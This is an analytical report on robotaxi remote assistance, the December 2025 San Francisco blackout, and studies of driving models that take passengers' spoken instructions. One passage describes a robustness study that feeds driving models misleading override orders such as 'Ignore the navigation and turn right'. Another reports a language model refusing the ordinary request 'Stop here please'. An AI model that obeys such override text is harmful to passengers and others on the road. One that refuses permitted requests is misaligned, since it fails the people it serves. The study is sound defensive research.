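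Waymo's recall fix is a cautious default of this kind. The updated software prioritizes staying stopped for a bus with active signals over getting out of other vehicles' way. But the rule applies only if the software classifies the signals as active. If the software accepts a false "No" about the signals, the rule no longer requires the car to wait.

With better perception, a car could reliably recognise flashing lights and stop arms, so it would not need to ask about them and could reject an answer that contradicts what it sees. The fixes so far have been difficult to judge from outside. According to Shepardson, the Austin school district counted five incidents in November 2025 after an earlier update, and NHTSA's new inquiry covers the months since then. Better perception could also make the remaining questions harder, because the car would handle the easy ones itself and ask only about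 scenes that people also find difficult to interpret.

### What the road record can show

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often assistants intervene, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate from the known errors. Waymo told him that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. If they asked for help once every 100 miles, they would send about 2 million requests a year. At one request every 10,000 miles, they would send about 21,000. One harmful answer a year would be an error rate of about 1 in 2 million in the first case and 1 in 21,000 in the second.

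The count of errors is also incomplete. Koopman attributes the large number of reports from Austin to the automatic cameras on its school buses, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. A wrong answer about a bus without such a camera might never become public. A wrong "Yes" that only keeps a car waiting would not become public either, nor would bad advice that the car correctly refuses.

Markey also asked each company to describe every recorded crash, disengagement or near-miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional wrote that it had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its published letter. Aurora repeated that its specialists do not operate the trucks, and Nuro said it had driven 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. Zoox referred the senator to its federal crash reports, which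 it says would mention any part its staff had played. But Waymo's San Francisco report shows that a crash report that doesn't mention an assistant may not rule out that one was involved.

The companies could test the refusal claim. Waymo could publish how many answers in the sample it already checks were wrong, how many of those the car refused, and what happened when it didn't refuse. It could also feed false answers to the software in simulation. The results for factual answers and suggested paths should be reported separately, because a system that refuses nearly every dangerous path might still accept most false statements about a signal.

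Waymo reports that over its first 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The cars had help from remote assistants during those miles, so the figure cannot show how safe the cars would be alone or whether the assistants' advice made them safer.

The figure puts a rough limit on the harm. If wrong advice often led to serious injuries, those crashes would raise Waymo's total. But dangerously passing a school bus adds nothing to the total if the car hits no one. The average also covers many software versions. In its recall filing, Waymo traces the autumn school-bus problem to a release from August 2025, so most of the earlier miles are weak evidence about how the newer software behaves near a bus.

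Comparisons with human drivers near school buses are similarly uncertain. Waymo says it is confident that its cars perform better and notes that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations by human drivers in a year, against about two dozen by its own cars when the NTSB opened its investigation. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals alone don't show which group performs better. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is much worse than human drivers', perhaps ten times worse. A firm comparison would require knowing how often each group encountered a stopped school bus.

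### The assistant after the Santa Monica collision

The Santa Monica case also shows a remote assistant giving useful help. After the car hit the girl, it stopped almost immediately in its lane, and she got up and walked to the kerb. An agent in Novi, the same town as the agent who had given the car in Austin the wrong answer, called 911. The agent later directed the car to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived. The NTSB is still investigating the collision, and its account does not mention any advice beforehand.

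Without this help, the car might have blocked the lane until someone came to move it. The emergency call probably mattered less. NHTSA (2026) notes that a crossing guard was nearby, so somebody else could have called, although the agent did not have to assume that anyone had. The car could also check the directions to the kerb more easily than the "No" in Austin, because its sensors could detect whether the way was clear.

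## How many cars one remote assistant can support

A remote assistant who is calling 911 about one car cannot answer a question from another, so each company has to decide how many assistants its fleet needs. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Waymo gave both numbers in a letter to Senator Markey of that date, but called its operator-to-vehicle ratio confidential.

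### Why 43 cars each is not the workload

At any moment, many of the 3,000 vehicles are charging, being cleaned or waiting for a passenger. The fleet drives 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles every hour. At an average of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars are moving at a time, or 23 per assistant. That ratio is higher on a Friday evening and lower at 4 am.

The 70 assistants also do different jobs. They include the senior team that handles collisions, whose members may spend a long time on a single crash. Some of the other tasks, such as checking that a cabin is clean, are unrelated to driving. About half of the staff work in the Philippines and do not handle the most complex cases.

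Waymo's assistants take requests from any car, one at a time, rather than each looking after a fixed group of 43. Their workload therefore depends on how often cars send requests and how long each answer takes. Waymo's figures limit this only loosely, so the same ratio of cars to staff could leave assistants almost overwhelmed or almost idle. Its cars drove about 340 miles for every hour that an assistant was on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, one request every 3 miles would keep about 66 assistants busy around the clock, one every 10 miles would keep 20 busy, and one every 100 miles only two.

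Waymo's fleet has grown since February. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), a post on a blog about driverless cars, puts it at about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. With 70 assistants, that would be 57 to 64 vehicles each, but Waymo may have hired more staff. The company expects requests per mile to keep falling and says it will adjust staffing to match. None of the other six companies that wrote to Markey gave a headcount. May Mobility wrote only that it employs "a relatively small number" of assistants.

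### How a queue forms

The average number of busy assistants is the number of active cars, multiplied by the requests each car sends per second, multiplied by the seconds each request takes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 2,000 cars are active, each sends a request every 30 minutes, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds:

2,000 × (1/1,800) × 30 ≈ 33 assistants.

With 70 assistants on duty, about half are free at any moment. If requests tripled, the work would occupy 100 assistants. Cars would send 3.3 requests a second, but 70 assistants can answer only 2.3, so the queue would grow by one request per second. After ten minutes, 600 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait more than four minutes.

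| Hypothetical situation | Requests per second | Assistants needed | Wait for a new request after 10 minutes, with 70 on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.1 | 33 | Almost none |
| Three times as many requests | 3.3 | 100 | 4.3 minutes |
| Normal number of requests, each taking 90 seconds | 1.1 | 100 | 4.3 minutes |
| Three times as many, but software settles half of them | 1.7 | 50 | Almost none |

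Harder questions therefore cause as much delay as more questions. The queue also remains after the surge ends. If the rate of requests returns to normal after ten minutes, the assistants need another eight minutes to clear the 600 waiting.

An operator needs some spare staff even without a surge, because requests arrive at random. If requests keep 33 assistants busy on average, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 40 seconds with 34 assistants and about one second with 40. Sharing the work also shortens waits. If each of the 70 assistants served only her own cars, a car would wait 27 seconds on average, because its assistant might be busy while others were idle. In a shared pool, the wait almost disappears. Waymo's separate certifications for different types of request reduce this advantage, since a free assistant may not be qualified for the next request in the queue.

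These formulas assume that one car's request does not make another car's request more likely. A power cut breaks that assumption.

### The San Francisco power cut

Three days after the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced the confirmation checks at dark traffic lights early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution." The checks had worked in smaller outages, but during the blackout too many cars requested them at once.

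The total amount of work may have been modest. If each of the roughly 7,000 dark signals the cars crossed that day had required one 30-second answer, the answers would have taken 58 hours in total, or about six assistants working for ten hours. Yet a staff of about 70 was overwhelmed, which suggests that the requests came very close together, that each took much longer than 30 seconds, or that few of the assistants on duty could answer them. Cars stuck in traffic may also have sent several requests each. Waymo described "a concentrated spike", which supports the first explanation, but it has not published the number of requests.

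Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested that poor handling of the queue might have made things worse. In his experience, the industry's systems for ranking, assigning and reassigning requests are often inadequate, and delays can then keep growing beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. He also said the assistants might have answered but the cars rejected everything they suggested.

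Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos showed cars standing in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. According to a later summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electrical substation that had caused the blackout. The summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a misreading of the number of stops, since only about 800 Waymo cars were in the area.

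It is hard to say how much of the congestion the cars caused. The failed signals alone produced gridlock, and police officers had to direct traffic. Waymo has also pointed out to the state regulator that when an assistant helps during a stop, this does not prove that the car needed help. The 40-minute ambulance delay is more serious evidence than the number of stops.

Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency workers call when a Waymo car is in their way. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's emergency staff called 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Bilal Mahmood, who led the city's March 2026 hearing on the blackout, contrasted that wait with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. The mayor recounted in Axios' *Power outage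 shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that he eventually called Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the streets.

Waymo could have reduced the load earlier by taking cars out of service. Its staff said at the hearing that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's forecasts for restoring electricity had been too optimistic. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". But software and management are difficult to separate here, because the rule that made cars ask for help at dark signals was part of the software, and Waymo's managers had kept that rule, which was designed for a small fleet, after the fleet had grown.

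### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change, the regional message that tells its cars about a blackout, reduces requests to assistants. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a company manager said at the hearing that a car with this information does not need to contact an assistant at a dark traffic light. In the queue model, this is like the last row of the table. The message also removes a human check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution, so safety depends on how well the cars judge dark junctions on their own. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but assistants had confirmed some of them.

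The change is specific to power cuts. An earthquake or a flood would make cars send many other questions at once, about debris, closed roads and people directing traffic. Smith noted that if the mobile network also failed, no assistant could answer. Waymo has also set up a system for ranking operational problems by priority, trained its hotline staff and promised the city an open line during large events.

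Mahmood wanted Waymo to employ more assistants and to be able to call in many more during an emergency. In the hypothetical example, 30 more assistants would stop the queue from growing, but only if they started work within minutes. Running fewer cars also reduces the demand for help, and Zoox does this when its staff are stretched. But cars already in traffic still need help until they have parked, so a company has to act before the queue becomes long.

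The public cannot check whether Waymo now has enough capacity. At a January meeting with the state regulator, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later released that figure. In March, it still would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of assistants to cars was, or when it would increase its capacity. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the blackout showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help.

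### When stopping is not a safe fallback

A four-minute wait matters mainly when the car cannot wait somewhere harmless. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of stops that caused trouble. They argue that a stationary car is less likely to hit anything, but that a minimal risk condition does not guarantee that the car stays out of other people's way. Developers assume that the car can wait somewhere harmless when they argue that a car without an answer simply comes to a safe stop.

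Their clearest cases involve several cars at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked the traffic lanes. In Austin, several cars pulled over because of severe weather, as their designers intended, but some of them partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Each car may have responded reasonably to its own uncertainty, but together they obstructed the road. They also list the Waymo car that a police officer moved after the 2026 shooting in Austin, because it had reportedly stopped in the way of an ambulance crew.

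The list is weaker evidence than its title, "AV stopping incidents", suggests. In four of its 11 entries, the problem was a vehicle that moved when it should not have, for example by driving through an emergency scene. In one of these, a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after a human driver had hit her. Tandon and colleagues blame a sudden stop for the additional harm, although the car was moving when it dragged her. Another entry is about a delivery robot. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and agencies report incidents inconsistently, so the list shows what can go wrong but not how often.

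Smith is stricter about cars that wait for help in a live lane. He accepts that a car is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it just pauses in traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car then depends on a person to complete its response.

Tandon and colleagues propose that cars should be better at interpreting what people around them want. They cite software that recognised a traffic officer's gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, although only under controlled conditions and with a fixed set of gestures. Smoke or a parked fire engine could hide the officer's hands. They therefore want the software to estimate its confidence in both the gesture and the person's authority, and to use that estimate in planning. They also recommend giving cars official data on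 roadworks. They did not test these proposals, but each would reduce the need for remote help, since a car that could interpret an officer's gestures would not need a remote assistant to do so.

### Ranking cars by urgency

If requests still exceed capacity, staff should answer the most urgent first. A car blocking an ambulance should come before one with a dirty seat, even if it has waited less time. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built software that ranks cars by how urgently they need attention. It can also flag a car that has not asked for help, which addresses part of Koopman's worry about cars that do not detect their own mistakes.

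In their system, each car regularly sends a short message with the road layout, the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and its own planned path. The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for a full set of camera images. A language model on a central computer uses it to write a brief description of the scene, an explanation and an assessment of the plan. The model also scores urgency from 0 to 10, where 0 means a safe and efficient plan, 5 a safe but inefficient one and 10 an immediate danger. The text should help remote operators understand the new scene faster when they switch from one car to another.

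Describing every lane line and vehicle in words would take more than 10,000 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Peng and colleagues instead convert each line or object into a single item and keep only those most relevant to the planned path. This reduced the working memory the model needed for each request to about a sixteenth.

To test the scores, they used recordings of human driving from a public dataset. To create examples of bad plans, they sorted the recorded paths into 15 types and gave some scenes a path of the wrong type, such as accelerating towards a car ahead. Another AI model drafted the descriptions and scores, and people corrected them. This produced 12,754 examples for training and 1,982 for testing. A score counted as a failure if it was lower than the human-approved score, or more than 2 points higher.

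| System | Input | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| FleetAgent | Compact messages | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | The same data in words | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same data in words | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Camera images | 15.9% |

FleetAgent is based on the Qwen model, and its failure rate is a fifth lower than Qwen's when Qwen is given a written description. It beats GPT-4o by only 1.5 percentage points, even though Peng and colleagues trained only FleetAgent on this task. They describe the comparison as a practical reference, not a controlled experiment. The failure rate also counts serious and minor mistakes equally. Scoring a 10 as a 2 could leave a dangerous car unattended, while scoring a 5 as a 4 would hardly matter, but each counts as one failure.

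At any moment, most cars need no help, so checking false alarms could take up much of the time the ranking saves. If 10 of 2,000 cars needed attention and the software wrongly flagged 5% of the others, staff would see about 100 false alarms and at most 10 real ones. The software would also need a lot of computing power. It took 4.4 seconds to assess one message on one processor, so assessing 2,000 cars every 10 seconds would occupy about 880 processors. Fewer would be needed if each handled several messages at once, which the software's small memory requirement is meant to allow. A car at 30 mph travels 59 m in 4.4 seconds, so the score can help staff set priorities but comes too late to prevent an imminent crash.

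A more basic limit is that the central computer receives only what the car has detected. It may detect that a plan leads into a known vehicle, but not that it leads into a child the car's sensors have missed. Peng and colleagues tested the system only on recordings, without remote operators, so it is not yet known whether the scores and explanations help staff answer sooner or support more cars.

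### Asking only when the answer is worth the wait

A car can also weigh the benefit of an answer against the time spent waiting for it. Suppose a car at a dark junction is 99.9% sure that it can cross safely, and that a wrong crossing is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay. Crossing without asking is then as bad, on average, as a delay of 0.001 × 1,000, or one minute. If an assistant's answer would remove 90% of the risk, asking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 0.9 minutes. The car should ask if the answer takes 10 seconds, but not if the queue is four minutes long.

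This rule makes cars less cautious when assistants are busy, which is acceptable only where a mistake would be minor. If a wrong crossing is as bad as 100,000 minutes of delay, an assistant's answer is worth a 90-minute wait, so the car should wait through almost any queue unless it has stopped somewhere dangerous. The calculation also depends on how accurately the car estimates its chance of being right. If it estimates 99.9% when the true chance is 99%, it underestimates the value of asking by a factor of ten.

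Giving the car better information, as Waymo's regional message does, avoids this trade-off because a more certain car gains less from asking for help. Waymo's blog post about the change doesn't include a test of how many requests the message prevents or whether cars make more mistakes at dark junctions.

### Making it safe to wait

An assistant can support more cars if none of them needs a quick answer. In a 2023 analysis, *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Cameron Hickert, Sirui Li and Cathy Wu examined whether a fleet could avoid having one person watch each car at all times, using merging into traffic as their example. A merging car may run out of road before a remote supervisor is free. If automated cars already on the main road cooperate, for instance by holding a gap open, the merging car can continue safely without the supervisor.

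Hickert, Li and Wu combined queueing theory with cautious assumptions about where every nearby vehicle could move. They found that cooperation between automated cars can make supervision more reliable by orders of magnitude. The number of supervisors needed per car also falls as automated cars make up more of the traffic, because a merging car is then more likely to have a cooperative one nearby. These are mathematical results for merging only, and they assume that the cars cooperate.

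In San Francisco, having more robotaxis on the same street seems to have had the opposite effect. Smith noticed in the pictures that some were blocking others, and suggested that a system may be unable to clear such a jam if it treats each car separately. If three robotaxis are stuck in a line, answering the last one's request doesn't help until the first one has moved.

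## Advice from the passenger

While a stuck robotaxi waits for a remote assistant, a passenger may already see the problem and can give advice without a data link or a place in a queue. The difficulty is getting the car to use that advice. Researchers have worked on driving software that takes advice in ordinary language since the late 2010s. Their experiments show clearer gains in comfort than in safety, and in several of them the car mostly failed to do what the person asked.

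### Goals, preferences, facts and commands

A passenger may tell the car where to stop, how to drive, what is happening outside or which manoeuvre to make. She is the authority on her own destination and comfort. She may be wrong about what is happening outside, and she usually knows too little about the surrounding traffic to time a manoeuvre.

| Kind of advice | Example | How long it applies | What the car has to find out |
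|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Stop by the blue door" | Until the car arrives or she changes her mind | Which door she means, and where near it the car may stop |
| Preference | "Slower, please" | Often for the rest of the trip | Whether driving more slowly would endanger or obstruct others |
| Fact | "That officer is waving us through" | As long as it stays true, perhaps a few seconds | Whether there is an officer, and whether the signal is for this car |
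| Command | "Overtake now" | A second or two | Whether there is a gap, and whether the rules allow the pass |

Suppose a passenger asks the car to stop by the blue door. Software turns her speech into text and then has to connect "blue door" to something in the street, which engineers call grounding. There may be two blue doors, or none that the cameras can see. The car must then find a legal space at the kerb near the door. If it has already passed the door, it has to stop a little further on or go round the block. Once it has found a space, it plans a path and checks it against its sensors, as it would a path from a remote assistant.

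A preference for a driving style needs no grounding, but it changes every later plan. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) illustrates this with the same trip in the same scene, planned in aggressive, standard and conservative styles. The aggressive plan overtakes earlier and the conservative one leaves larger margins, but the safety constraints are the same in all three. This single example shows only that a planner can separate style from safety.

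A passenger's remark can combine a command with a factual claim. If a passenger says "Slow down, there's a child behind that van", the car may be unable to check the claim, because the van would hide a child from its sensors too. Slowing down is still the right response, because driving 50 m at 15 mph instead of 30 adds less than four seconds. Even if only one such warning in ten were right, the car would lose about 37 seconds for each correct one.

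An instruction can also have parts that apply at different times. For example, a passenger might ask the car to keep its lane until the roadworks end and then move over for the exit. The car has to store the second part, detect when the roadworks have ended, and drop the request if the route changes in the meantime.

### An early model that took advice

In *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) built what they believed was the first neural network to use a person's advice while controlling a vehicle in real time. They asked for advice rather than commands because they thought commands could cause problems if the passenger was not watching the road. Their model accepted advice about what to do ("stop at the intersection") and about what to look at ("there is a pedestrian crossing").

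The training data were 5,675 video clips of about 20 seconds each, mostly of city driving around San Francisco, with records of the driver's speed and steering. Annotators watched each clip and described, as a driving instructor might, what the driver did and what she should pay attention to. The researchers then rewrote the descriptions of the driver's actions as instructions, so "The driver went straight" became "Go straight".

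The network processes each image in four steps:

1. An image network divides the picture into 12 by 20 regions and describes each region *i* with a list of 64 numbers, *x*ᵢ.
2. A language network turns the advice into a list of the same length, *u*.
3. The model multiplies the two lists number by number. A sentence about pedestrians can therefore strengthen the numbers that respond to pedestrians and weaken the others.
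4. The model gives each region a weight *α*ᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and predicts a speed and a steering angle from the weighted regions.

A display of the weights as a heat map lets the passenger see whether her advice has changed what the model looks at.

Kim and colleagues measured how much the predictions differed from what the human driver had done. They compared their model with an earlier one that also used weights but took no advice.

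| Training | Advice during the test | Median speed error | Median steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | None | 3.98 km/h | 3.92° |
| What to do | What to do | 4.25 km/h | 3.53° |
| What to look at | What to look at | 3.28 km/h | 3.78° |
| What to look at | None | 3.55 km/h | 4.01° |
| What to look at, with a penalty for forgetting it | None | 3.36 km/h | 3.96° |

Kim and colleagues write that all their advice-taking models did better than the others. But in their table, the model given only advice about what to do predicted speed slightly worse than the model given no advice. It predicted steering better, which makes sense because advice like "turn left" has more to do with steering than with speed.

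The last row comes from a further training step. The researchers wanted the model to look in the right places even when nobody spoke, so they added a penalty for any difference between its weights with and without advice:

penalty = *λ* · Σ *α*ᵢ(with) · log[*α*ᵢ(with) / *α*ᵢ(without)]

The penalty is zero when both sets of weights are the same, and *λ* sets its strength. With this step, the model's speed error when tested without advice was 0.62 km/h lower than that of the model without advice. With advice during the test, it was 0.70 km/h lower. Nearly 90% of the improvement in speed therefore came from training with advice. The improvement in steering disappeared without advice during the test.

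These tests favoured the advice. The annotators had seen what the driver did, so advice such as "stop at the intersection" revealed part of what the network had to predict. All the advice was correct, and the network only predicted what a driver would do in a recording. In 2020, Kim and other colleagues continued the work under the name "advisable learning", with a model that learned to link observations to actions, such as stopping because a pedestrian is crossing.

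### Talk2Drive on the road and on a laptop

Talk2Drive, a system from Purdue University, lets drivers make spoken requests in a real car. A speech recogniser transcribes the request, a large language model interprets it, and the system runs a matching command on the car. *LLM4AD* (2024), a review of language models in driving, reports that Talk2Drive reduced the rate at which drivers took over by 56.3% to 100% across scenarios. With a memory of the driver's earlier requests, the system had a takeover rate of 0.07, compared with 0.14 to 0.29 without it.

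In these experiments, the takeover rate measured how well the car suited its driver. A takeover by a driver fed up with slow driving counted the same as one that prevented a crash, so the figures are good evidence that people were more content with a car that took their advice, but weak evidence that the car was safer. Unlike most robotaxi passengers, the participants could also reach the controls.

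*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested the same software without a car. The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, spoke 30 commands for motorways, junctions and car parks into a laptop and repeated the test with four language models.

| Language model | Average time from speech to command | Longest time | Distance at 30 mph in the average time |
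|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 25 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 41 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 49 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105 s | 235 m |

These times don't include how long the passenger takes to notice something and decide to speak. The delay hardly matters for "slower, please", but "overtake now" is out of date before the car can act on it. A passenger's advice avoids the delay of a mobile network only if the software that interprets the advice runs in the car. Newer or smaller models may be faster, but for urgent advice the longest delay matters more than the average.

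The mistakes were more worrying than the delays. When a tester said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. All four models responded to "Please speed up" by choosing a lane change to the left. In the test with Claude Opus 4.5, the speech recogniser returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", but the system still ordered a lane change to the left. A system should not start a new manoeuvre when it receives no words, and a check for an empty transcript would have caught this error.

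Feakins and colleagues present the results as proof that such failures can happen, but make no claim about how often. They also compared the models' choices with those of a simple keyword program and found 57% to 70% agreement. The keyword program itself wrongly answered "Please speed up" with a lane change, so agreement with it does not measure accuracy.

### Do a passenger's words improve the plan?

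Since about 2024, much of the research has moved to vision-language-action models. These networks take camera images and text and produce a driving plan, and they build on large models trained on huge amounts of text and pictures. To test them, researchers need examples of what passengers might say. *doScenes* (Roy, Perisetla and colleagues, 2024) adds short instructions of this kind to recordings of real driving. Annotators imagined themselves in a taxi and wrote what they would have told the driver to make the car move as it did.

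Researchers from the same laboratory then gave these instructions to OpenEMMA, an open-source driving model that plans from the front camera and the car's recent motion. In *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026) report that the instructions reduced the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path by 98.7% across 849 scenes.

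Almost all of that reduction came from about 20 scenes. Without instructions, the model sometimes planned points far outside the street, which raised the average error to about 6,200 m. With instructions, the average error was still 79 m. After the researchers removed the worst 2.5% of results, the error was 2.88 m without an instruction and 2.93 m with one, so instructions made the plan slightly worse on average.

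Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues also report a 5.1% improvement for well-phrased instructions. Many scenes had instructions from several annotators, and this figure uses only the one that produced the smallest error in each scene, which a passenger couldn't identify in advance. The best of several results is usually better than the average even if the wording has no effect, and the worst instructions were worse than none by a similar amount (3.11 m).

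Some individual cases are more encouraging. In one scene, the model had planned a left turn into oncoming traffic, but when told "Go straight when the stoplight turns green", it planned to go straight. However, the researchers picked this example to show what good wording can do. Each clip also took about 20 minutes to process, which is far too long for use on a road.

*doPlan* (Roy, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with longer drives and included instructions that were wrong for the scene. Nineteen licensed drivers wrote 5,154 instructions for recordings lasting 30 seconds to eight and a half minutes. The team gave four models either no instruction, the right one, one from an unrelated drive, or one altered to request a different action, such as moving to the left lane instead of the right. The table shows the average distance from the human driver's path over the next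 five seconds.

| Model | No instruction | Right instruction | Unrelated instruction | Altered instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA | 3.34 m | 3.31 m | 3.36 m | 3.34 m |
| AutoVLA | 2.66 m | 2.78 m | 2.85 m | 2.87 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.98 m | 2.10 m | 2.11 m | 2.08 m |
| Alpamayo 2.0 | 1.45 m | 1.83 m | 1.82 m | 1.86 m |

Three of the four models produced plans less like the human's when given the right instruction. Alpamayo 2.0, the most accurate model, reacted most strongly. Its error rose by about a quarter, almost regardless of what the instruction said.

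Timing explains part of this. The models received the whole instruction near the start of the recording, but the first manoeuvre in it came a median of 24.6 seconds later. Only 9.8% of these manoeuvres fell within the five seconds that the models planned. A model that starts to move left as soon as it receives "turn left at the lights" will do worse than one given no instruction. Roy and colleagues therefore argue that a car should keep an instruction in memory and decide when it becomes relevant, which none of the four models did in the test.

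### Does the car do what the passenger asked?

Similarity to a human driver's path is a poor measure of whether a car follows instructions, because many different paths can satisfy the same instruction. A car can also pass a test by accident, for example if it always turns left at a junction where the test asks for a left turn.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) removed this kind of luck by testing conflicting requests in separate runs of the same scene. The passenger might ask the car to turn left in one run and go straight in another, with the same street, traffic and starting position. Both requests were safe and possible, and a program with access to the map had carried out each of them. A car that always turns left would complete half of the individual requests but never both requests in a pair.

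The main tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator in which the car's actions affect what it sees next. They used 64 pairs of requests, each in three wordings. Some requests were for a single action, and others were for a speed to hold, a particular parking space or a series of steps.

| Driving model | Single requests completed | Pairs completed |
|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.2% | 0% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.1% | 1.0% |
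| SimLingo | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1.8% | 0% |
| OneVL | 0.5% | 0% |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.3% | 0% |

Together, the six models completed 118 of 2,304 requests. In 110 of those cases, or 93.2%, the same model failed when the instruction asked for the alternative. No model completed a pair in all three wordings. All 360 attempts at requests for several stops in order, or for a second choice if the first was unavailable, failed.

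The criteria were strict. To count as parked in space B204, the car had to be entirely inside the lines, pointing the right way and stationary for long enough. Under looser criteria, SimLingo satisfied 49% of single requests and 36% of pairs, so the instructions had some influence on where it went. The six models are research systems that had not trained on these maps, and their scores don't measure how well any company's robotaxi would follow an instruction.

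The benchmark's clearest finding is that a car can drive safely without doing what the passenger asks. In a second set of tests, built from recordings of real streets, Alpamayo 1.5 completed all 60 runs without a collision or leaving the road, but it did what the passenger asked in only 11.7% of them and completed no pair. A company that reported only the safety result could truthfully describe the car as an excellent driver while leaving out how rarely it followed the passenger's instructions.

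### Vague and misleading instructions

People also mumble, leave out details and say "left" when they mean "right". In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) tested two models, LMDrive and BEVDriver, on simulated routes and changed only the text of the navigation instructions. Both models combine sensor data with an instruction in a language model, then predict where to drive. The researchers reworded each instruction, made it vague ("Make a turn up ahead"), added spelling mistakes, or replaced it with a misleading order such as "Ignore the navigation and turn right."

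The driving score in the table runs from 0 to 100. It combines how much of the route the car completed with penalties for collisions and broken traffic rules.

| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
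| Misspelt | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

Misleading orders roughly halved the scores on the short routes, mostly because of unfinished routes. BEVDriver's route completion fell from 81% to 43%, while its score for avoiding collisions and violations hardly changed (0.87 to 0.86). LMDrive's collision and violation score fell a little more, from 0.94 to 0.86.

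The test counts a car that obeys "turn right" as having left its route, even though the same turn would be correct if the order came from a passenger who had changed her mind. The experiment shows that a sentence can easily override the navigation, which is a problem if it comes from a child, a radio or a prankster. It is much weaker evidence that the car then drives dangerously.

Results on the full routes also suggest that the scores are unstable. Spelling mistakes, which should not help a car drive, raised LMDrive's score by more than nine points. When the researchers had another language model write the misleading orders, BEVDriver lost only 13 points on the short routes instead of 33. Hamid and colleagues consider vague instructions the most serious problem for real use, since the car may choose a plausible but wrong turn without any sign of uncertainty. A car could often avoid this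 by asking "Left or right?", but only if it detects that the instruction is incomplete.

Researchers have studied late instructions less than misleading ones. A simple test would replay the same scene and give the instruction "turn left here" two, four and six seconds late. A good system would turn if it still could. Otherwise, it would carry on and tell the passenger that it had missed the turn.

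### Is the passenger a good adviser?

A passenger can judge depth, hear and feel what is happening, and remember what happened just before. A remote assistant's screen leaves out most of this. Glare on a camera lens doesn't affect the passenger's view, so her mistakes are less likely to coincide with the car's. Only she knows exactly where she wants to get out, such as at the blue door. She is also at risk if the car makes a bad decision.

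But a driverless car can't count on its passenger's attention. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep in a robotaxi on his way home from a birthday party late at night. He woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. A passenger at Level 4 is entitled to sleep, so the car may ask her a question but must be safe even if she doesn't answer.

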